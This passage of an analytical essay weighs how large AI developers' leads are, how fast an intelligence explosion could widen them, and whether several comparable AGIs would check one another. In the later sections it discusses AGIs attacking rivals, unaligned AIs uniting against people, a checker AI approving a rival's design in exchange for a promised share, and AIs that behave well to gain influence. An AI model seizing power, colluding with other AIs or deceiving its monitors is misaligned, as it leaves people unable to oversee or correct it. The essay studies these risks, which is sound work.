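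The result is weaker evidence about jumps than it looks. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent, because it would suggest that engineering effort limits AI more than the gradual growth of models does. He also wrote that it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had been investing in automated proof. He had no trend to extrapolate, but by 2025 there was a short one, from four problems solved in 2024 to five a year later. That progress was fast, and he had thought it unlikely, but surprisingly fast progress can still be continuous. Language models improved more abruptly, from two problems in six to five within months, although the contests were different and OpenAI's winning model had not been released to the public.

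Two companies reached the same standard at the Olympiad in the same week. The timing doesn't show how close they were, because the contest takes place once a year and either system might have been ready months before the other. The score is also too coarse to show this, since two systems of quite different strength would have scored the same if both could solve five of the problems and the sixth was far beyond either. The Olympiad does show that neither company was as far ahead as DeepMind had been at Go, where Christiano had estimated a ten-year lead. Yudkowsky's winning forecast did not require one company to reach that standard alone, so its success doesn't support his view that a project may reach AGI by a path its rivals have missed.

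### What companies keep back

Wei also said that OpenAI did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics for several months. During that time, anyone comparing released models would have underrated the company. The same happened with GPT-4, which according to OpenAI finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release.

Release dates would still give the right gaps if every company waited equally long, but in 2026 companies clearly did not. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but at first gave access only to selected partners (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). It released Claude Fable 5, from the same family, to the public on 9 June. In May Google DeepMind described AI Co-Mathematician, a system for mathematical research that is listed in Epoch's data as unreleased and without an overall score.

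Mythos Preview could change the order at the top. Epoch's list puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first from 23 April, narrowly ahead of Fable 5, which came out in June. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic was level with or ahead of OpenAI before GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and the 47-day gap in the table above results from Anthropic's release policy.

Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated its claims for Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model was a major advance in writing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in, and placed it about seven months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not count this as a discontinuity, since its threshold was ten years. But seven months is as long as the gap between closed and open-weight models, and several times the median stay at the top of the index, so an advance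 too small to count as a discontinuity can still double a company's lead.

Outsiders can't tell how large the hidden leads are now. The known delays, between two and seven months, are about the same size as the gaps that Epoch and AISI measure. The public record is therefore good evidence that no leading company has been years ahead of the others, but it doesn't reliably show which one is ahead or whether the second is two weeks or six months behind.

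### Scores and power

Benchmark gaps are also an imperfect measure of gaps in power. Epoch AI says its index has the same limitations as the tests it is built from. For most of 2023 OpenAI had the best model by a wide margin, but this gave it no control over its competitors, which kept raising money and hiring.

Models also differ in price. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The same budget would pay for about 45 times as many DeepSeek runs, so a follower could do more of the easier work than the leader. The low price doesn't help with tasks the follower's model can't solve, and those tasks might decide a contest between AI projects.

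### Why they have been close

Progress on the index has been fairly steady, and at least three companies have stayed within months of one another. Someone who in 2018 expected gradual progress and several competitors could count this record as a success, but the two facts may have separate causes.

The companies share most of their methods, including the transformer. People also move between them, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Investors have put enormous sums into several of them at once, much as Christiano expected. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), though several of those companies deny this.

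These causes explain the timing of the leads better than smooth progress does. GPT-4's lead, the longest on record, came when the index was rising slowly, and OpenAI gained it largely by building a bigger version of what it already had. The closest thing to a sudden change was the release of OpenAI's first o1 reasoning models in September 2024. DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model four months later, though that model did not fully close the gap. AISI's two jumps in April 2026 came from different companies. In these cases, abrupt progress coincided with close competition.

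The record gives some support to Christiano's remark that a long lead gets harder to keep as the world speeds up. The pace of progress nearly doubled after April 2024, and no model has since led for even a third as long as GPT-4 did. But Epoch's estimate of the lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four, and a few years of data about a handful of companies can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of money.

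Events late in 2026 may offer a better test. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai allegedly delayed its releases as a result. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If Chinese models, now three to six months behind, fall nine months behind, as the Tom's Hardware article suggests they might, the gap will have widened because their developers lost access to chips and to the leading models' outputs, not because the technology jumped.

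## How fast would progress have to be for a lead of months to become decisive?

Since 2023 the gaps between leading AI developers have mostly ranged from a few weeks to about seven months, and no company has used one to overpower the others. The same gaps would matter more if AI improved faster, because the leader would be more doublings of capability ahead. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much AI could speed up AI research, and most assumed the speedup would come without a sudden jump.

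### Davidson's three years

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) asks how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He counts AI as able to automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to it within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. He assumes that capabilities improve continuously as research effort accumulates.

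He measured progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that an AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20 per cent of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

He then worked out how fast developers would cross that distance. Without help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once that run used so many of the world's AI chips that its share could not rise much further. This gave a takeoff of eight years, which a more careful model of human investment lengthened to twelve. When he let AI take over a growing share of software research, chip research and the wider economy, the takeoff shortened to five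 years. He also ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the ranges he thought plausible. The median takeoff was about three years. It was shorter than ten months in one run in ten and longer than twelve years in another one in ten.

The model covers only the world's largest training run, so it leaves out rival projects. In the full version, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson wrote that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world. All else equal, he wrote, this means "fewer relevant AI actors" and a higher chance that one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, though he did not estimate how much higher.

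The median distance in Davidson's simulations was about 2,000-fold, and crossing it in three years means doubling effective compute about every 3.3 months. A project with a six-month lead would then have about 3.5 times as much effective compute as its follower, which seems too small an advantage for world domination. But Davidson also expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year, because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold. A follower six months behind would reach AGI when the leader was at least halfway through that step. Bostrom's 2014 example, in which the leader won, had almost the same timing.

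Davidson's forecast for world output was also less smooth than Christiano's. Christiano expected each doubling of output to take about half as long as the one before. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of doublings would take a third or a quarter as long, and he saw more than a 20 per cent chance that one would take less than an eighth as long. In that last case, output might double over ten years and then double again in about one, which would fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even though Davidson's model contains no discontinuity.

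### When better software pays for itself

Forethought's later work focuses on the final stage, when AI does the research. This could lead to what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving AI software on a roughly fixed stock of computers and progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

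Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. Researchers measure the balance between these effects with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1, and more time when *r* is below 1, in which case the explosion dies out.

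Small differences in *r* matter a great deal. Suppose that doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort, and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. A thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | about 6 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 4.5 years |

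A project three months ahead would be far in front in the first case. In the last, its advantage would shrink after the first few months.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that *r* was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They combined this range with guesses about the initial speed-up from automating research and about how far software could improve before hitting limits. Assuming that AI has already automated AI research, they gave about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

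The guess about limits came from asking people how much more efficient than the human brain software might become. In the comments, one author conceded that the uncertainty was much larger than the simulation allowed and that they should have given more weight to very dramatic explosions.

There is little evidence on the value of *r*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their estimates put a lot of the probability above 1, but the ranges also included values below 1. They also thought that the data on the inputs and outputs of AI research were too poor to settle the matter. The evidence therefore fits both a lead that becomes enormous within months (*r* = 1.2) and one that gradually loses its value (*r* = 0.7).

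The loop could also extend beyond software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, considered one version in which AI also improves chip technology, and a "full-stack" version in which it takes over the whole chain of production, including making the chips. They expected a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. This is sensible, because one company can improve software in secret with chips it already has, but it needs thousands of suppliers to build factories, and those suppliers can bargain or sell to someone else.

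### AI 2027's front-runner

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes a smooth takeoff with one leader, a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its competitors start out 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain gets ahead by concentrating on AI that speeds up AI research, and each of its models improves on the one before. It trains its public model with 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, compared with about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, and builds data centres that could handle 10²⁸, while its rivals spend heavily on data centres of their own.

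Later in the story, OpenBrain's AI researchers make algorithmic progress about fifty times faster than people would alone, and they would go faster with more computing power for experiments. At that speed, a week brings roughly a year of ordinary algorithmic progress, so a rival three months behind is behind by about twelve years of progress at the old pace. This happens even though the rival is still only three months behind on the calendar and OpenBrain's progress has been continuous.

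The assumed lead looks too large, though. In mid-2026 OpenAI's best public model was 47 days ahead of Anthropic's. Three to nine months is closer to the gap between the leaders and Meta or the strongest Chinese companies. Having a single leader makes the fictional story clearer, but it leaves out a close competitor, whose existence might be the most important fact about the real industry.

Computing power does not currently give any company such a lead. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027 and become concentrated in the leading AGI companies. It expects the largest two or three to have 15 to 20 per cent each, so there would be at least two very large projects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia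 H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google may have been first. Even on the central estimates, OpenAI had only about 1.4 times as much computing power as Anthropic, or half a doubling.

A front-runner like OpenBrain would therefore need better software, or earlier use of AI researchers, to extend its lead over its rivals. It could keep its best model to itself for research, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both withheld models from the public for months. But a company several weeks behind would probably have its own research AI before the first company's lead grew very large, unless research had already become many times faster.

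### Limits on the feedback

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 per cent to final training runs. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. Better use of each experiment might make up for this, but nobody knows to what extent.

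Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examined whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more staff or chips. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they assumed that research effort has too. This gives a return to research of about 1, which is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in Forethought's models. But those models assume that AI does all the research. AI currently does only part of it, so better AI raises total research effort by less.

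Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop of AI improving AI research would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made that research at least 15 per cent more productive. They based this on the index's past trend, in which each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues thought this was very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about elevenfold over the same 16 points.

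This is good evidence against a self-sustaining loop over that period as a whole, but weaker evidence against one in its last few months, because the 9 per cent is an average and the authors think the return has been rising. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent return would be about 17 per cent, already above the threshold for a self-sustaining loop. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the authors wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

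Acceleration could also come in short spurts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of AI development than others. Suppose two steps each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cut that step's computing to zero, overall efficiency would only double. The first company to do this would have at most a twofold advantage, however quickly it got there, and would lose it when the next company did the same. The improvement might also be narrow, with AI advancing quickly in coding and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and much more slowly at the messier work on which economic or military power depends.

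Another limit is the time it takes to turn a research improvement into a better model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, modelled this process much as epidemiologists model a disease. If each gain in research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation of AI, the gains keep growing, and if it leads to a smaller one, they die out. Even when the gains grow, each generation has to follow the one before. If each gain produces one twice as large in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the extra gain can double only about every six months. Doing more research per day does not remove this limit unless it also shortens the cycle.

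Burtsev also modelled several organisations at once. With closed laboratories, the leader started at the threshold and the others below it, and their abilities gradually drifted apart. With open laboratories, each one was below the threshold, but improvements spread between them well enough to put the group as a whole above it. The open group went from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years and the closed group in 6.1. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, so the years are not forecasts.

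Leakage is an uncertain way to preserve a balance between developers. Sharing improvements helps followers keep up, but it may also speed up the whole field, which would make any remaining lead matter more.

### What developers had measured by late 2026

Companies report large increases in their own researchers' use of AI. Cunningham and colleagues quote Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with people's. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

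OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running coding AI for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June and about $600 by late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). Willison guessed that a steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers were using its best model weeks before anyone outside could.

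These mostly measure what goes into research. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made AI improve eight times faster, and a budget can grow 100-fold because it started near zero. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times.

METR also tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1 per cent improvement, though METR considers the figure very uncertain. Six AI models started from the March 2026 record with up to $10,000 of computing power and made only small contributions.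 The test was hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements, but an intelligence explosion would also have to continue after the easy improvements ran out.

Public results showed no clear acceleration by the spring of 2026. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 11 points in eight and a half months, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate since 2024. Public models trail internal ones by months, so a recent acceleration might not have reached the index yet.

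### Real leads at three speeds

Each year, developers have been increasing the computing power in their training runs four- to fivefold, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Together, these double effective compute about every three months. The table applies that pace, and paces three and ten times as fast, to three leads measured since 2023. The two faster paces match those that Davidson and Houlden considered about 60 and 20 per cent likely. In August 2025, before the latest coding agents, METR asked forecasters whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave it 8 per cent.

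| Lead | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (OpenAI over Anthropic, mid-2026) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 4 months (best models over best open-weight models) | 2.5 times | 16 times | about 10,000 times |
| 7 months (American over Chinese models, average since 2023) | 5 times | 128 times | about 10 million times |

The entries are ratios of effective compute. A 16-fold ratio corresponds to about 18 points on Epoch's index, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A company selling the older model would lose most of its customers to one selling the newer model, but it would be an overstatement to say that the newer model could overpower the older model's owner.

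At today's pace, all three pairs are near-peers, which fits what has happened. At three times the pace, OpenAI and Anthropic would still be close, but the open-weight developers would be behind by a year of progress at today's pace, and the Chinese companies by nearly two. At ten times the pace, even a six-week lead would equal more than a year of today's progress, and the companies further back would be too far behind to compete.

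Nobody knows which ratio is decisive, so the two thresholds used here, tenfold and thousandfold, are guesses. If it is tenfold, a company with a seven-month lead would reach it if progress were about 1.4 times as fast as now, and one with a six-week lead would reach it if progress were nearly seven times as fast. If it is a thousandfold, they would need progress about four times and twenty times as fast as now, respectively. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in their power over the world, but they do not say how large.

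The faster pace would also have to last. For a seven-month lead to mean 128 times as much effective compute, effective compute has to double every month for seven months. If an explosion at the fastest speed in the table ran out of easy improvements after two weeks, it would multiply the leader's existing advantage by about three. A company six weeks behind would later make the same gain and shrink that advantage to its earlier size, unless the leader had used it in the meantime.

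## Would several comparable systems hold one another in check?

Some people would find it reassuring if no developer got far enough ahead to overpower the others, so that several AI systems of similar strength existed at once. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes *Gaming the Future*, a book published by the technology non-profit the Foresight Institute, as very optimistic. The hope is that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the American constitution.

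A constitution that divides power protects citizens partly because citizens hold the offices that check one another. Rival AIs could check one another just as well without protecting anyone else. People would benefit only if the AIs remained rivals and at least some of them cared about human welfare.

### When one AI can defeat the rest

In the draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled a conflict between two AGIs, a term they use only for AI that plans strategically, seeks power and can improve itself. The first AGI wants to disable the second before it becomes a threat, and the second wants to defend itself. In their model, an attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence, while a finished defence stops every attack.

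The outcome depends on how long the first AGI needs to prepare its attack (*A*), how long the second needs to prepare its defence (*D*), and how far the second lags behind (*L*). The defence is ready a time *L* + *D* after the first AGI is able to start work on its attack. There is therefore a single winner if

*A* < *L* + *D*.

A follower that can build defences as fast as the leader can build attacks still loses, because it starts later. The leader wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, however short the other is. In one of the paper's illustrations, the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, which makes the chance of a single winner about 0.3 per cent. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, a single winner is practically certain.

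The gaps measured in 2026 seem more worrying in this model than they do commercially. Anthropic's best public model was 47 days behind OpenAI's. If a defence took a month to prepare, an attacker would have about eleven weeks to ready a successful attack on a rival that far behind, and eight months for a rival seven months behind. Both seem like plenty of time for an AI better than any human hacker to prepare a cyberattack.

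The formula does not include the length of the takeoff, because both AGIs go through the same takeoff, one after the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the takeoff's length and shape do not affect polarity, contrary to Bostrom's example of a takeoff that speeds up towards the end. They differ because their model assumes that a finished defence works however much more capable the attacker is. They regard this assumption as an open question, and Bostrom's view seems more plausible for very large capability gaps, since a system with a hundred times its rival's effective compute could probably get round defences that would stop an equal.

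The model also assumes that nobody prepares a defence until the second AGI exists. Human engineers and weaker AIs could start much earlier, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend developing AI that finds and repairs security flaws automatically. If this work starts early enough, the lag between the first and second AGI stops mattering. Continuous progress makes an early start easier because slightly weaker systems will exist before the dangerous ones do. This is a better reason to find continuous progress reassuring than the expectation of comparable systems, since even a company that is far behind can have its software repaired.

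How much a head start would help depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Studies of computer security suggest that attack is easier when both sides spend little, but that defence may become easier as they spend more. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. If that chance is 50 per cent, the attacker will almost certainly know of a flaw that the defender has missed. If it is 99 per cent, the attacker still has about a 63 per cent chance of knowing one, and if it is 99.9 per cent, about a 10 per cent chance. With these invented numbers, better AI for both sides eventually favours the defender, but only once both can find nearly all the flaws.

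### Whether the leader would attack

An AGI that could win might still decide not to attack. In the later versions of the model, each AGI compares the value of ruling alone, of sharing the world, and of attacking and failing. Suppose it values ruling alone at 100 and sharing at 50. If a failed attack would leave it with 40, it should attack whenever its chance of success is better than one in six. If failure would leave it with nothing, it needs a better than even chance. If it valued sharing at 90 and failure at 40, it would need a chance of more than about 83 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest making failed attacks leave an AGI worse off, and building AGIs that gain little from having more once they have a reasonable amount of what they want.

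An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has less reason to attack, because it might lose to an earlier rival while its defences were weakened. This fits the present industry fairly well, since companies keep their best models private for months and none can be sure of being first.

Having more rivals also helps keep any one system in check, since a single winner has to defeat all of them. An AGI with a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals has a 59 per cent chance of defeating all five, if the chances are independent. They might not be, because five companies that run the same operating system on the same kind of chip could all fall to one attack.

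Stability in this model requires short lags, early defences or severe consequences for failure, whether or not the AGIs are aligned. An AGI that cared about people might attack a rival because it expected the rival to harm them, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by a pivotal act.

### What an aligned minority could keep

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think a world of several AGIs would be safer for people. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many AGIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may have some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do. They accept that a long war between AGIs could kill people as bystanders, and that if war were frequent, a world with one dominant AGI might be safer.

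The example works only if AGIs turn out aligned or unaligned independently of one another. Developers use mostly the same methods, so a mistake in one company's training is likely to be in the others' too. In the extreme case, where either all AGIs are aligned or none are, having a hundred of them is no safer than having one.

The aligned AGIs would also have to hold on to their share of the world. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a reason to think they could. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI did to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should do as well as the AI, leaving people with about 99 per cent.

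The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

An unaligned AI seems to have an advantage because it knows what it wants, while people are still working out what they want for the distant future. Christiano answers that people can meanwhile acquire flexible influence, such as money, and decide later how to use it. If an unaligned AI gets rich by running a good business, an aligned one can run the same kind of business and pay the profits to its owners. He assumes that any plan for shaping the long-run future has a similar counterpart that would give people flexible influence.

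Christiano listed eleven ways this could fail, beginning with the difficulty of alignment itself. If safe AIs are worse at planning than unsafe ones, people cannot copy the unsafe ones' best strategies. Small differences in growth rate add up. Suppose safe AIs double their resources every twelve months and an unaligned AI doubles its every ten. If the unaligned AI starts with 1 per cent of all resources, it draws level after about 33 years. If both grew twelve times faster, it would draw level in less than three years. This is why he wants methods of making AI safe that barely reduce its capability.

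Other failures would remain even if alignment put AI systems at no competitive disadvantage. An unaligned AI could threaten to kill everyone with a plague that would not harm it, and people could not make an equivalent threat. It may also care more about the distant future and so reinvest what people would spend, though Christiano expected this to give it only a one-time advantage. In the discussion under his post, he was particularly worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

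Dai objected that an AI that defers to its user will inherit the user's mistakes, which unaligned AIs can exploit. Christiano replied that he meant an AI that pursues what its user really wants in the short term, including to become richer and to stay in control, rather than one that follows narrow instructions such as starting a car company. Dai thought this made the AI more competitive but made its actions harder for the user to check. He seems right that making an AI competitive conflicts with keeping it easy to check.

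Christiano's argument depends on aligned AIs being about as capable as the unaligned ones. It does not matter whether the unaligned AIs are similarly capable to one another, and a single aligned project far ahead would be even better. The argument also applies mainly when aligned AIs are in the majority. In the 10 per cent example, the unaligned AGIs can copy anything the aligned ones do, and there are enough of them to win a war.

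### Deals that leave people out

Dai argued in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that AIs would probably cooperate with one another far more easily than people can. Two AIs could merge into one whose goal is a weighted mixture of theirs. If one held 60 per cent of their combined power, its goal might get 60 per cent of the weight.

Hanson had hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves by law, and that the same law would protect people's property and so give them a comfortable retirement. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace. He also pointed out that safe AIs would lose ground if they could not merge too. An AI that lets a human switch it off would seemingly be unable to merge with one that doesn't, so a basic safety feature might exclude it from the strongest coalition.

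Merging would remove one of the main reasons for AIs to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that their AGIs will not bargain, citing the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that rational parties may go to war if they hide their strength or can't trust each other to keep an agreement. A weaker AGI gains nothing from making concessions if the stronger one can still attack it afterwards. AIs that could make binding agreements would avoid that war, but they could also use such agreements to unite against anyone unable to take part. Mutual restraint therefore protects people only if the AIs can make deals well enough to keep the peace but not well enough to unite, or if their deal includes people.

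Yudkowsky said in 2021 that dozens of close competitors would not save anyone. He explained why in *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He thought people could not join in because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, and so cannot tell whether it will keep its word.

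He applied this to schemes in which one AI checks another's work. Suppose an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips has to check a design by an AI that secretly wants to make staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains more by approving the design than by reporting it, even though the two have never discussed their plans.

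The example depends on AIs that can verify each other's commitments, and nobody knows how soon that will be possible. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* raises two doubts. An AI's values probably won't fit a neat formula that it could combine with another's, and an AI may lie about which code it is running. Today's AIs cannot merge, and their ability to cooperate will probably improve gradually. Meanwhile, they would have to rely on contracts, reputation and courts, which people can use too. This is a reason to expect Yudkowsky's outcome later, but it doesn't rule it out.

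Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that AIs might seize power in an abrupt "coup", and that people would have very little chance of controlling extremely powerful unaligned AIs. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong to treat checks between AIs as a matter of the AIs' incentives. Developers can train AIs to compete, for example by searching until they find one that raises convincing objections to another's proposals. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the AIs would want to cooperate and this kind of training would also fail to produce useful critics. A single company could do this training with its own models, so Christiano's argument doesn't depend on there being rival projects.

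Another of his replies does depend on how AI develops. He expected that before any AI could overpower humanity with advanced nanotechnology, other AIs would have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. Aligned AIs could also use up the "free energy", his term for unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively. An unaligned AI would have less to seize if others had already secured vulnerable computers and taken the profitable businesses. This argument requires smooth progress and wide use of safe AI, but the safe AIs could all come from one leading company.

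The Alignment Forum post *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* makes the case that such systems could ally against people, without relying on any unusual decision theory. It describes two industrial nations that both want a tribe's land and hate each other more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation against the other. But the two nations' envoys meet far more often than either meets the tribe, which gives them more chances to bargain. The nation that received the offer hints at it in these negotiations, its rival makes a better one, and the two settle at the tribe's expense.

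At Berlin in 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments, nearly all European, agreed rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. But rivalry sometimes protected weaker countries. Britain and France agreed in 1896 to leave the centre of Siam independent as a buffer between their colonies, although Siam had already lost land to France. Ethiopia defeated Italy that same year, partly with weapons bought from other Europeans. These countries survived where stronger powers wanted something from them or wanted to keep it from a rival.

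The alliance that Yudkowsky and the post describe needs AIs that are similar in strength and unaligned. If one AI were far stronger than the rest, it would have little reason to share with them. If some of the strongest AIs were aligned, they would represent people in the negotiations.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. If they are right, building several wouldn't help, because none of them would care about people and a balance of power among them would protect only the AIs. The argument depends on the AIs being unaligned but not on their being closely matched, so people who accept it have little reason to care whether there is one dominant system or several.

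In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that superintelligence carries a significant chance of human extinction but doesn't think extinction is almost certain. One of his reasons is that people might design it to be humble, cautious and multilateral, so that it would not impose its own judgement on everyone else. Such an AI would be safer even with a decisive advantage, so this protection would not require rivals.

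### Harm without a winner

Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes a disaster in which no single AI takes over. AIs become much better at pursuing what people can measure, such as profits or reported crime, than what people care about, and society slowly loses the ability to correct its course. Meanwhile, training produces some AIs that want influence and behave well to get it. Eventually a war or natural disaster causes many of them to fail at once, and people can't recover control. Christiano's later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* adds a reason why people might not notice the danger. AIs would know their fields better than any human, think faster and be very numerous, and the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it could itself be automated. These scenarios require unaligned AIs, but those AIs could be copies of one company's model.

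Competition drives the main story in AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 post about multipolar failure. Companies buy AI that helps managers, then AI that replaces them, because firms that automate faster win more business. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. Each tries to produce as much as it can. By the time people realise that this is using up the land, water and air they need, the companies are too well defended and too important to everyday life to shut down. Christiano objected that the owners had good reason to want AI that served them, since they also lose, ending up with no profits from firms they nominally own. Critch answered that he saw the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment. On that reading, his story needs both competition between companies of similar strength and AI that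 does not serve its owners' long-term interests. Close rivals make the outcome more likely in this story, because a company without them could slow down without losing business.

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) argues that a world with several advanced AI systems would still risk catastrophic bargaining failure even if each system were successfully aligned. For example, two AIs could each serve their own government faithfully and still start a war.

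Suppose two countries dispute something worth $10 trillion, and a war would cost each $1 trillion. If both know that the stronger has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it expects to gain $8 trillion from fighting and the weaker expects nothing. Any settlement that gives the stronger country between $8 trillion and $10 trillion is better for both. But if the weaker one wrongly believes its chances are even, it expects $4 trillion from a war and will not accept less. Together they then demand $12 trillion, so no settlement can satisfy both. AIs may be better than diplomats at estimating the odds, but each government would still have a reason to make its own side look stronger than it is, and an obedient AI would help it do so.
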